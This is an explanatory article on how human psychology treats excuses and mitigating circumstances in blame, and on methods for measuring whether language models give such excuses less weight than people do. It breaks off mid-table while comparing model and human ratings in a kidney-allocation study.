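# How language models weigh excuses and mitigating circumstances when they assign blame

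## What excuses are and how they soften human blame

People who judge a wrongdoer usually consider his situation as well as what he did. A mitigating circumstance is any detail that lowers the blame he receives, such as a threat against him, an emergency or a mistake about the facts. Psychologists study this effect with vignettes, short stories about someone's conduct that participants read and rate. Researchers have also given such stories to large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and compared their ratings with people's. People are the baseline for this comparison, but how much they reduce blame depends on the excuse, the harm and the question the researcher asks.

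### One act, six stories

Daniel drives off in his neighbour's van without asking. The neighbour, a plumber, can't reach his customers and loses a day's pay. This plain version of the story gives a reader no reason to blame Daniel less.

If a man with a knife threatens to stab Daniel unless he fetches the van, Daniel acts under duress, which means that another person threatens the agent (the person who performs the act) with serious harm unless he does it. In a case of provocation, there is no man with a knife, but the neighbour has just knocked Daniel's elderly father to the ground and laughed, and Daniel takes the van in a rage. Provocation is a wrong or an insult grave enough that the agent acts in anger before he has recovered his self-control. In a case of necessity, Daniel's daughter is struggling to breathe, no ambulance is free, and the van is the only way to the hospital. Nobody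 threatens him, but circumstances force him to choose between breaking a rule and letting a greater harm happen.

In another version, a hire firm has told Daniel that his van is the white one outside with the key in it, and he gets into the wrong white van. His excuse is ignorance, which means that the agent doesn't know, or has a false belief about, a fact that makes his act harmful. Philosophers discuss ignorance as part of the epistemic conditions of responsibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes as the cognitive properties a person must have to be responsible for something. In the last version, Daniel has lost his job and owes two months' rent, and he uses the van for a day of paid deliveries. Hardship (poverty, illness, or some other misfortune) gives a person a pressing motive and makes it harder to act decently,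 but still possible.

A justification makes the act permissible. Necessity is the standard example. If the drive saved the girl, Daniel did what he ought to have done, and he owes the plumber a day's pay but has little reason to feel remorse. An excuse leaves the act wrong but reduces or removes the blame. Ignorance can excuse someone completely if a careful person would have made the same mistake. Provocation and hardship normally excuse only in part, so most readers would blame Daniel less if he had been angry, but they would still blame him.

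Duress is harder to classify as an excuse or a justification. A lost day's pay is so much less serious than a stab wound that one could argue Daniel did the right thing, which would make the threat a justification. If the man with the knife had instead ordered Daniel to break the plumber's arm, that argument would be much weaker, because the act would seem wrong and the threat would only excuse it.

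### Wrongness, responsibility, blame and punishment

A rating of "how bad" can mean at least four things. Wrongness is a property of the act. Responsibility is how far a person must answer for an outcome. Blame is moral criticism of the person for what he did, and punishment is what others should do to him in response.

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish calling an act wrong from blaming a person for it, partly by whether a speaker must be able to justify the judgment. Someone can say an act is just wrong and decline to explain. But "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" sounds odd, because blame depends on facts about the person, such as whether he caused the harm, meant it, and could have prevented it. An excuse supplies facts of this kind, so it can reduce blame without changing the judgment that the act was wrong.

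Excuses also often leave responsibility unchanged. When Daniel takes the van under duress, he still takes it on purpose and still causes the plumber's loss. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, treat responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame, and they ask about the two separately. Malle and his co-authors drop the word from their theory as "hopelessly equivocal", since researchers have used it to mean causing something, having a duty and deserving blame. They also cite older experiments in which intention, foreseeability and justification affected responsibility ratings less than blame ratings. So a study that measures responsibility will probably find less softening than one that measures blame for the same story.

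Punishment usually follows blame, though not by definition. Brink and Nelkin (2024) describe excuse and blame as inversely related, because an excuse makes blame inappropriate, and they mention the idea that punishment expresses blame. Similarly, the fault principle in criminal law holds that the state may punish only the blameworthy, and that only people at fault are blameworthy. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) argues that this principle is false, while acknowledging that no principle of criminal law is more canonical.

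### The path model of blame

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how people decide whether to blame someone for a bad event. Kelly Shaver's 1985 account lists five things that raise responsibility: causing the harm, knowing the consequences, intending them, acting freely, and appreciating that the act was wrong. In his account, people blame someone only after considering and rejecting that person's justifications and excuses. Bernard Weiner's 1995 account centres on control. He argued that people hold someone responsible when that person could control the cause of the outcome, and that their anger or sympathy follows from this judgment of responsibility. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, objects that Shaver described how people ought to judge more than how they do, and that control can't separate deliberate from careless harm, since the person could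 have acted otherwise in both cases.

The path model, the core of the theory by Malle and colleagues, branches on whether the act was intentional. It starts when someone notices an event that violates a norm, such as the disappearance of a plumber's van. They then consider what caused it. If a flood carried the van off, the plumber may be furious, but he has nobody to blame. If a person took it, whoever is assigning blame considers whether that person took it intentionally.

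When people judge an intentional act, they consider the agent's reasons. Blame ranges from minimal, when the reasons justify the act, to maximal, when they don't. When people judge an unintentional event, they consider whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and whether he could have foreseen it and was physically able to stop it.

Some direct evidence supports this order. In one set of experiments, participants read about a norm violation and could ask any questions before deciding who was to blame. They mostly asked first about cause, then about intention once they knew that a person was behind the event, then about reasons once they knew that the person had acted on purpose. When the experimenters offered pieces of information instead, participants were quickest to accept the kind that this order predicted, even with two seconds to decide. In another experiment, participants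 heard, for instance, that Eric broke Monica's arm, and most took it for an accident. They revised their blame more slowly when they next learned about Eric's reasons, which made them reconsider whether he had acted on purpose, than when they learned whether he could have prevented the injury.

Observers consider both necessity and hardship at the reasons step. A wish to serve a greater good is one of the paper's standard examples of a reason that justifies an act. In another example, a man tries to rob a petrol station. Observers take his intention for granted and wonder about his reasons, such as whether someone forced him or he hoped to pay his sick wife's medical bills.

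Duress belongs at the same step, as the case of the robber suggests. Malle and colleagues accordingly classify it as a justification, but they use that word for any socially acceptable reason for an intentional act and apply "excuse" only to unintentional events. Under the older distinction between permissible acts and merely forgivable ones, a man who breaks someone's arm because he is threatened with a knife still has an excuse, which affects blame through his reasons for acting. Malle and colleagues suggest that people imagine themselves facing his decision and find his reasons good enough if they sense that they would have done the same.

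Someone who pleads ignorance claims that he didn't intend the wrong. Daniel meant to drive a white van away, but he didn't mean to take his neighbour's, so his blame depends on whether he should have checked and whether he could have. "I had no idea" is a popular excuse but, on the authors' reading of the evidence, often an insufficient one, because the listener can reply that the speaker should have known. It works better if the speaker made some effort to find out.

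The theory doesn't treat provocation separately, and it isn't obvious where it should go. Angry Daniel acted on purpose, so his reasons matter, but his reason is revenge, which Malle and colleagues list among the motives that increase blame. Provocation would have to reduce blame in some other way, perhaps because rage interfered with his choosing. They do report, from studies that don't fully agree, that the most effective excuses often involve a disturbance in how someone forms an intention, though their examples are psychological disorders and brain abnormalities. On this account provocation can both increase and reduce blame, and experiments are needed to find out how much it mitigates.

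The same goes for the size of every other effect. The path model predicts that a good reason lowers blame and that a graver act needs a better reason, but it doesn't quantify either effect. No theory here gives a correct amount of leniency that could be used to score a person's or a machine's judgments.

### Two experiments

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) independently varied what an agent wanted, what the agent believed and what happened. Visitors to a website read stories about people like Jenny, who is welding metal in a sculpture class with a partner. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't. She either thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand or thinks the weld is harmless. The partner either suffers a burn or happens to let go in time. Combining these three facts gives eight versions, which Cushman wrote for each of eight settings, for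 a total of 64 stories. Each participant judged eight stories on a seven-point scale. Separate groups of 160 rated wrongness, blame, permissibility or punishment.

The table shows what share of the variation in average ratings within a setting each fact explained. Interactions and error make up the rest.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
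| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief explained participants' judgments better than any other factor, whichever question they were asked, so a false belief is a powerful mitigating circumstance. But it affected judgments of wrongness at least as much as judgments of blame. This doesn't fit the simple definition of an excuse as something that reduces only the blame and leaves the act wrong. When asked about Jenny's behaviour, participants seem to have counted what she believed as part of it.

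Outcomes affect blame and wrongness differently. People blamed Jenny more when someone's hand was burned, even if she had neither wanted nor expected it. The effects of belief and outcome were also nearly additive. Removing Jenny's belief that she would cause harm lowered blame by about the same amount whether or not anyone got hurt, and it didn't cancel the blame added by the burn. People therefore still tend to place a little blame on someone whose honest mistake injures another person.

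In a further experiment, the partner lets go of Jenny's metal, picks up another hot piece and burns herself. Participants blamed Jenny less when she had tried to burn her partner and this accident followed than when she had tried and nobody was hurt. Cushman's explanation is that people use two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for its cause, and in the other, they start from the act and consider the agent's mind. When they find that someone else caused the harm, they partly clear Jenny. Malle and colleagues think that participants averaged the blame for Jenny's attempt with zero blame for her partner's accident.

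These percentages don't apply to every case, because they depend on how starkly the stories stated each fact and because a burn is only a moderate harm. Cushman did not vary threats, insults or need, so his evidence covers only ignorance and intention.

*Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition* (Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, 2006) examines duress in three experiments in which participants read about a homicide and judged how responsible the killer was. The researchers varied how far outside circumstances coerced him and how far he endorsed the killing and accepted it as his own, which philosophers call identification. The more he identified with the act, the more responsibility participants gave him, even when the constraints were so powerful that he had no other option.

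Whether a threat excuses someone depends partly on how he felt about what he was forced to do. Suppose Daniel is forced at knifepoint to harm a plumber. A Daniel who is horrified is a different case from one who has been longing to get back at the plumber, even though neither can refuse. When a vignette leaves out how the coerced man felt, readers may supply his feelings themselves. Woolfolk and colleagues also asked about responsibility rather than blame. Mitigation tends to reduce judgments of responsibility less than judgments of blame, so their result doesn't show how much blame would have changed.

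### Where human leniency runs out

Correspondence bias, which social psychologists also call the fundamental attribution error, is a general tendency to explain people's conduct by their character and underrate the pressure of their situation. The homicide experiments seem to show a related tendency, since participants held the killer's attitude against him even though they had read that he had no choice. But it is hard to call them simply mistaken, because someone who thinks blame is about what an act reveals about a person might do the same on reflection.

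How much weight people give the agent's intention also depends on their perspective. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) had 623 participants in China rate six stories of harm. Rated intention predicted blame far more strongly than rated outcome did (standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.26). In their later studies, participants who took the victim's place gave more weight to outcome than to intention, and onlookers gave intention less weight when the harm was severe. Young and Saxe (2011) doubt that the rule "intent matters" holds for every kind of moral judgment.

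Outcomes can also affect blame indirectly. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe a "backwards inference", in which people who know the outcome revise their view of what the agent was thinking. Cushman's stories stated what Jenny believed, which leaves little room for this. Outside the laboratory, people have to guess what someone believed, so an excuse that depends on what the person knew is most open to doubt when the harm is worst.

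Psychologists disagree about whether a wish to blame distorts people's judgments. Mark Alicke has argued that people form a negative impression first and then interpret the facts to fit it. In his best-known experiment, participants saw a speeding driver as more of a cause of a crash when he was rushing home to hide cocaine than when he was rushing to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have inferred that the driver with the cocaine drove faster or less carefully, which nobody measured. They also cite four of their own studies, in which participants blamed someone and then received new information. If people wanted to blame, mitigating information should have changed their judgments less than incriminating information did. It changed them about as much, and participants ended up at the same average level of blame as those who had received all the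 information at once. This is decent evidence that people take a clear excuse into account, though the researchers who ran the studies also proposed the theory that the results support.

### Giving the same story to a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next fragment of a word. In much of that text, people accuse, excuse and forgive one another, so it contains the patterns of human blame. In post-training, developers then train the model further on example answers, and on human ratings or automatic scores of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and replies in a certain way. Either stage could produce a leaning in its moral verdicts.

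Researchers test a model by giving it a vignette and a question with a fixed set of answers. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader and the soldier under him both know, but the platoon leader picks that building, and the strike injures the workers. The model then rates how much the general should be blamed, choosing from "high", "medium", "low" and "no". It answers separate questions about the other two men and about responsibility. The researchers asked each question in four ways. The model either answered at once, reasoned step by step, gave a verdict and then reviewed it, or considered intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation before answering.

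## How to measure whether a model gives an excuse less weight

To measure how much the general's ignorance reduces the blame a model assigns him for the artillery strike, a researcher has to ask about both a general who didn't know about the workers and one who did, then take the difference between the two ratings. A single rating of "medium" isn't enough, because the model might have given the same rating to a general who knew.

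Let B be the average blame that a judge assigns to a story, where the judge can be a group of people or a model that answers many times. The mitigation effect, M, is the drop in blame when the story gains a mitigating detail:

M = B(plain) − B(with the detail)

The mitigation gap, G, is the difference between people's drop and the model's:

G = M(human) − M(model)

The model gives the detail less weight than people do if the gap is positive, and more if it is negative.

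The ratings in this example are invented. People and two models read about Daniel taking the van, with and without the man with the knife, and rate Daniel's blame from 1 (none) to 7 (the most possible).

| Judge | Plain story | With the threat | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | |
| Model A | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Model B | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Both models have a higher baseline severity than people, meaning they rate the plain theft more harshly. Model A is a point harsher than people with or without the threat. The threat lowers its rating by two points, as it does for people, so Model A gives the threat as much weight as they do. Model B's rating falls by only 0.6 points, so it gives the threat less weight. Someone who tested only the version with the knife would find both models harsher than people and might wrongly conclude that both give duress too little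 weight.

Subtraction assumes that a point represents the same difference in blame everywhere on the scale, which is debatable. As a share of the distance between the starting rating and the minimum, people's ratings drop 44% (2 of 4.5 points), model A's drop 36% (2 of 5.5), and model B's drop 11%. By this calculation, even model A gives the threat slightly less weight than people do, though model B gives it far less. Nothing in the psychology of blame establishes which calculation is right, so a good study reports all four averages so that readers can do either. Studies that ask for a choice between two actions have no ratings to subtract and need a related measure, such as the contextual preference shift used in work on necessity.

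### Why overall agreement can't settle the question

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations of models' moral judgment focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. Most research on models' moral judgment does not measure whether a model gives an excuse less weight. Researchers often express the match with human judgments as a correlation, which reaches 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step.

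A model's blame ratings can correlate closely with people's even if the model gives no weight to excuses. Suppose people rate five wrongs of increasing gravity 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for blame, and always rate each one point lower when there is an excuse. A model that matches the human rating for each plain version and gives the excused version that same rating has a correlation of 0.94 with people across the ten stories. The correlation stays high because the ratings vary much more with the gravity of the wrong than with the excuse. Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between people and GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, across 464 moral scenarios. That result is impressive, but it is compatible with almost any treatment of excuses.

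A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's but differ greatly on individual stories. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a study by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues (2025), who compared ratings of 60 situations by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's, yet differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. Their baseline severity therefore differed from people's, but that could also be true of a model with no mitigation gap, like model A.

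Checking how close a model's ratings are to the human average doesn't help much either. Model A misses that average by one point on both versions of Daniel's story. A model that rated both versions 4.5 would also miss by one point each time, even though the threat made no difference to its ratings.

### Varying only the excuse

The basic design is a matched pair of vignettes that are identical except for the mitigating detail. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) adapts a human study of this kind, in which a patient who needs a kidney has a habit that harms his health. In one set of stories, only his knowledge varies: he knew the risks, he didn't know but could easily have found out, or he didn't know and had no access to the information. The models answered the same questions as the people in the original study, about responsibility and about who should get the kidney. The paper also adds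 versions in which a person or an AI agent had given the patient wrong information. The models' answers are enough to calculate M for these versions, but G also requires human ratings.

Studies with human participants randomly assign each person to read one version, because people who read both can guess what the researcher is interested in and may adjust their second rating to seem consistent or merciful. The equivalent for a model is to start a new conversation for each version, so that its answer to one can't affect its answer to the other. All other settings should stay the same for both versions, including whether the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers (reasoning mode).

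Even in a matched pair, adding a man with a knife makes the story longer and puts more text between the theft and the question, and either change might affect a model's answer. So the plain version should also get an extra sentence with no moral relevance, such as "The van was parked under a lime tree, and it had rained that morning." The mitigation effect is then the difference between the blame the model assigns in the lime tree version and in the knife version.

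The researcher should also word each excuse in several ways, because a gap that appears with only one wording might be due to that wording. They should ask about wrongness, blame and punishment separately, preferably in separate conversations, much as Cushman used separate groups of people. Comparing people's judgments of blame with a model's judgments of wrongness could suggest a gap where none exists.

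### Ceilings and identical answers

A model that already gives the harshest possible rating can't rate anything more harshly, which distorts the subtraction. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked people and models to rate conduct from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and put each question to the models ten times. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated executing surrendering troops −4 every time, while people averaged −2.49. It also rated shaking a crying baby until it suffered brain damage −4 every time, while people averaged −3.49.

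Suppose a model would rate a plain story 8 if a seven-point scale allowed it, and an excuse lowers that rating by two points. The researcher records 7 for the plain story and 6 for the story with the excuse, so M is 1 instead of 2. If the excuse also lowers people's ratings by two points, the ceiling creates a false gap of one point. The ceiling can also hide a real gap when people's ratings cluster at the top of the scale, as they might for an atrocity, because M(human) is then too small. Stories about moderately serious wrongs avoid most of this problem.

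Models' ratings also vary much less than people's. For the original stories, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of people's ratings was between about 1 and 2.4, while GPT-4o-mini's was below 0.3 for all but one story. The human figure measures disagreement among hundreds of people, who differ for many reasons, and the model figure measures only chance variation among ten answers from one model.

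Psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation before comparing it with another, which can mislead when a model's ratings vary less than people's. If an excuse lowers people's blame ratings by 2 points with a standard deviation of 2, and a model's by 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standardised effects are 1 for people and 2 for the model. The model then appears to give the excuse twice as much weight, although its rating fell by only a tenth as much. Comparing raw scale points is safer because standardising can hide a real gap or even reverse it.

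Grizzard's two models had a related problem, in that they used few different scores. Across the 60 situations, one used only nine and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, according to Ohio State University. When a model's scores come in coarse steps, a modest excuse may leave one story's rating unchanged and move the next by a whole step. The error could go in either direction, and the only real remedy is to average over many stories.

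### Labels and the order of options

Many studies ask models to choose from a list of answers, and the choice can depend on the list. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an experiment by Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024). Takemoto gave models stories about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. In each story, one of two groups will die, and the model chooses the outcome by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2".

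Oh and Demberg tested consistency by presenting each dilemma in 16 ways. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the most stable of the four open models, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions in fewer than 13% of cases. For the other three, the figure was between 0 and 1.3%. Llama changed 20% of its answers when they merely renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", 37% when they swapped which story carried which label, and 19% when they swapped the order of the stories.

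Oh and Demberg also found that a preference for a label can look like a moral preference. Takemoto's software had split the features of the stories unevenly between Case 1 and Case 2. For example, the option that spared more people was Case 1 about three times as often as it was Case 2. A model that picked Case 1 regardless of the story would seem to favor saving more people. When Oh and Demberg balanced the positions, some models showed no clear preference on several features and chose more or less at random.

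A study of blame has the same problem if it always lists the answers from "high" to "no". A slight bias towards "high" does little harm if it raises the ratings of both versions equally, since the subtraction removes it. But if the bias is so strong that the model answers "high" whatever happens in the story, M falls to zero and the study reports a false gap. A real gap can disappear if the excused versions happen to use an order that favours low answers. Researchers can prevent both errors by using each order equally often for each version.

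It isn't clear how far these flip rates apply to blame. Choosing which strangers die is unusually hard, and the models Oh and Demberg tested did well under the same prompt changes when one option killed nobody. Deciding how much to blame a man who acted under a threat is probably between the two in difficulty.

### Small changes of meaning

An excuse can depend on a single word. "He knowingly took the neighbour's van" and "he unknowingly took the neighbour's van" differ by two letters, and a model that responds mainly to a text's overall wording could easily treat them alike.

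In a similar test, Schröder and colleagues took 30 scenarios from Dillion and colleagues and changed the meaning of each while keeping the wording almost the same. In one scenario, they changed a person's reason for cutting off a local elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81.

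Across all 30 scenarios, ratings from the 374 American participants, each of whom rated only one set, shifted by an average of 2.20 points. The average shift was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments. The correlation between the original and reworded ratings was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, which responded almost the same way to both versions. Llama and Centaur, at 0.80 and 0.83, did not differ significantly from people on this measure after correction for multiple tests, though they did on other comparisons.

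If a model misses short changes in the text, a study of excuses could show a false gap, or at least one that the researcher could easily misread. M(model) would be small even though the model might give full weight to an excuse that took up three sentences. One check is to change a fact of about the same length that has nothing to do with excuses, such as the size of the plumber's loss. If the model responds normally to that change but not to the threat, the gap is more likely to concern the excuse. If it responds to neither, it is probably missing short changes in general.

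The rewording results call for some caution. Some of the new sentences are bizarre (someone rescues "a tree from an injured kitten"), and a model might treat them as typos, even though people and models were told that surprising words were intentional. The four models are also old by 2026 standards. But even the more responsive ones shifted their answers only a little more than half as far as people did, and a researcher who measured mitigation with one-word changes would have found a large gap in all four.

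### Irrelevant details that move the verdict

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short anecdotes before moral questions. The anecdotes were pleasant (a quiet Saturday breakfast), neutral (brushing out a hairdo after a party) or unpleasant (a foul-smelling drunk grabbing "your" sleeve). The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer, which can shift even when its most likely answer stays the same.

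The table gives some of the results. In the clear cases, the model chose between following and breaking a moral rule. For the everyday acts, it judged a short description of someone's behaviour. For the Reddit disputes, it decided whether a person who had described a personal conflict was in the wrong.

| Model and answer | No anecdote | Neutral | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, follows the rule (clear cases) | 96.2% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 66.5% |
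| Qwen3-4B, "It's wrong" (everyday acts) | 11.9% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1, "It's wrong" (everyday acts) | 29.0% | 35.5% | 32.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, writer at fault (Reddit disputes) | 48.5% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4.1, writer at fault (Reddit disputes) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Unpleasant anecdotes often had the largest effect, but the neutral column matters more for measuring excuses. In the Reddit disputes, a neutral anecdote cut the probability that Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, would find the writer at fault by 26 percentage points, to less than half its original value. A researcher who added an excuse and saw the same drop, with no neutral version for comparison, would credit the excuse with an effect that any extra text could have had, and would miss a real gap. GPT-4.1's answers about everyday acts moved the other way, with a neutral anecdote raising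 "It's wrong" by 6.5 points. An excuse that lowered the figure by the same amount would seem to have no effect, and the study would report a false gap.

These anecdotes are a harsher test than the lime tree. They average 941 characters, compared with 57 for the everyday acts, and they concern the judge's day rather than the wrongdoer's situation. GPT-4.1's judgments, the only ones from a large model among the four, also hardly changed on the Reddit disputes. Irrelevant influences affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite older experiments in which a pleasant smell made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. The human group should therefore read the neutral sentence as well.

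Deciding what counts as neutral also takes some judgment. Shaw and colleagues removed anecdotes about events such as a death in the family, because these might reasonably excuse someone from his usual duties, but they concede that moral irrelevance is subjective. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reuses their anecdotes and adds a check by two experts. Over 30 vignettes, the experts agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant to the dilemmas. A control sentence in a study of excuses needs at least that much checking, because a careless one might suggest an excuse. If the control sentence were "It had rained that morning," a sympathetic reader could decide that Daniel took the van to stay dry.

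### Stories the model may already know

The best-known vignettes in moral psychology are on the internet, often with the average human ratings beside them, so a model's training text may include both, which researchers call contamination. A model that has learned the published ratings for both versions of a story can reproduce the human mitigation effect without being able to weigh a new excuse, and this hides a real gap. Contamination can also create a false gap if a model recognises a famous story, gives the usual verdict and misses the excuse that the researcher has added.

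Familiar wording seems to affect models' answers. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reports tests with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Aya-23 (35 billion parameters) favoured diverting the trolley in 2.8% of its answers with the classic wording and 100% with an equivalent story set in the sky. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 98.8% and 100%, so not every model depends on the wording this much. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), changing the surface wording lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on multiple-choice ethics questions, compared with 5.1 on mathematics. Those ethics questions have right answers, so the result may not carry over to vignettes about blame, which usually don't.

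It is harder to show that a model has memorised a particular text. One method shows the model the original among altered copies and counts how often it picks the original. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) applies this to descriptions of places. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, picked the original for 47.2% of both published and unpublished descriptions, when chance would give 25%. Because the two rates were the same, the result doesn't show that the model had memorised the published descriptions. It may have preferred the more natural text. A researcher testing vignettes this way would need unpublished ones for comparison.

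Testing models on stories they are unlikely to have seen is simpler. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) takes 12 scenarios from an unpublished database and removes morally loaded words that might hint at the expected answer. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) repeats an earlier experiment about breaking rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, with new vignettes that weren't online until after the models' training data ended. People responded to some of the new vignettes in unexpected ways, and the models' judgments still matched theirs, which memory of published results can't easily explain.

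The experiment was about whether an act breaks the wording or the purpose of a rule, so it doesn't show that models would do equally well on new stories about threats or mistakes. A gap of zero between a model and people on a famous vignette is weak evidence that the model weighs excuses as people do. The evidence should be stronger if the same result appears with new stories and new human ratings.

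## Ignorance and false belief

When Daniel drives off in the wrong white van, how far his mistake excuses him depends on how he came to make it. If nothing about the van shows that it is the wrong one, he has no reason to suspect his mistake. If the plumber's name is on the side in large letters, Daniel is just as ignorant, but he should have noticed. If a passer-by told him the van was the hire firm's, the passer-by caused his false belief and may share the blame.

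### When ignorance excuses fully

The philosopher Rik Peels has asked which kinds of ignorance can fully excuse a person, and *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) builds a logic on his answer. Peels describes four kinds of ignorance. Suppose the van belongs to the plumber. In disbelieving ignorance, Daniel believes that it doesn't. In deep ignorance, he has never considered the question. In suspending ignorance, he has considered it but hasn't made up his mind. In warrantless ignorance, he correctly believes that the van is the plumber's but doesn't know it, perhaps because he is guessing.

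Peels argues that only disbelieving and deep ignorance can fully excuse someone for failing in an obligation, leaving him with no blame for the result. Suspending ignorance only reduces his blame. In Peels's example, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. If he has no sign that anything is wrong, he is blameless. But suppose he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is already open. He remembers that his family often leaves bars half eaten, and gives her the piece anyway. He deserves some blame, but less than a father who knew about the poison, because he still doesn't know.

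Kubyshkina and her co-authors put the full excuse into a formula about possible worlds, which here are the scenarios that a person treats as possible. They write Iφ for "the agent is excusably ignorant that φ":

Iφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at w but not at any other world w′ that the agent considers possible from w.

The innocent father satisfies this formula because the chocolate is poisoned in the actual world, w, but in none of the other worlds he considers. The father who heard the news doesn't satisfy it, because he considers at least one world in which the chocolate is poisoned. To cover deep ignorance, the logic allows a statement to be neither true nor false in a world, as it is for someone who has never thought about it. A rule for announcements describes how news can turn excusable ignorance into inexcusable ignorance.

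The formula describes what a person has in mind, but not what he should have considered. If Daniel never wonders whose van it is because he never thinks about other people's property, he is deeply ignorant, but most people would probably still blame him. Experiments on ignorance therefore usually also need to distinguish someone who could easily have found out from someone who couldn't.

### How people judged patients who didn't know the risk

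Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*, tested this distinction using cases of patients who had harmed their own health. Two patients need a kidney transplant, but only one kidney is available. The patient who doesn't get it will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. Patient A has no unhealthy habit. Patient B drank heavily, abused drugs or smoked, but stopped after the diagnosis and now has the same prospects as A.

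When the patients chose whether to take up the habit, they either knew of the risk to their kidneys, didn't know but could easily have found out, or didn't know and couldn't easily have found out. Most people in their community knew about the risk in the second case, but most didn't in the third.

Chan and colleagues recruited 520 people online and kept the 445 who passed every attention check. Each participant read about all three habits, but at only one level of knowledge. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that B was responsible for the habit, that B was responsible for the kidney failure, and that it would be B's own fault if A got the kidney because of B's habit. They also chose who should get the kidney.

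B's knowledge affected the fault ratings only modestly. The average was 5.17 when B knew the risk, 4.77 when he could easily have found out, and 4.57 when he couldn't. Participants rated B significantly more at fault when he knew than in either of the other cases, which did not differ significantly from each other. They grouped the cases differently when choosing who should get the kidney. They gave it to A 71% of the time when B knew and 70% when he could have found out, but 62% when he couldn't. Chan and colleagues suggest that participants had something like negligence in mind when making this choice. The Model Penal Code, a model statute for American criminal law, likewise distinguishes people who should have known of a risk from people who could not reasonably have known.

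### How the models judged them

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce gave these stories to 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They ran seven of the models both with and without reasoning mode, for a total of 19 configurations. They ran ten conversations per configuration and treated each conversation as one participant.

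In the three added versions about misinformation, a "third party", "another person" or "an AI agent" had told the patients that the habit does not create a risk of kidney failure. Combining six levels of knowledge with three habits produced 18 stories, and each model received all of them in a single conversation.

The table compares the models with people on the three levels that both judged. The human figures are averages across the three habits, and the drops are calculated from unrounded figures. The models' middle figures, marked ≈, are calculated from their averages at the two extremes and their overall average.

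| Rating (1 to 7) | Judge | B knew | B could easily have found out | B couldn't easily have found out | Drop, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit | People | 5.95 | 5.96 | 5.93 | 0.01 |
| | Models | 6.38 | ≈5.89 | 3.87 | 2.51 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure | People | 5.39 | 5.15 | 4.98 | 0.41 |
| | Models | 5.07 | ≈4.52 | 2.08 | 2.99 |
| At fault for missing the kidney | People | 5.17 | 4.77 | 4.57 | 0.61 |
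| | Models | 3.82 | ≈3.43 | 1.45 | 2.37 |

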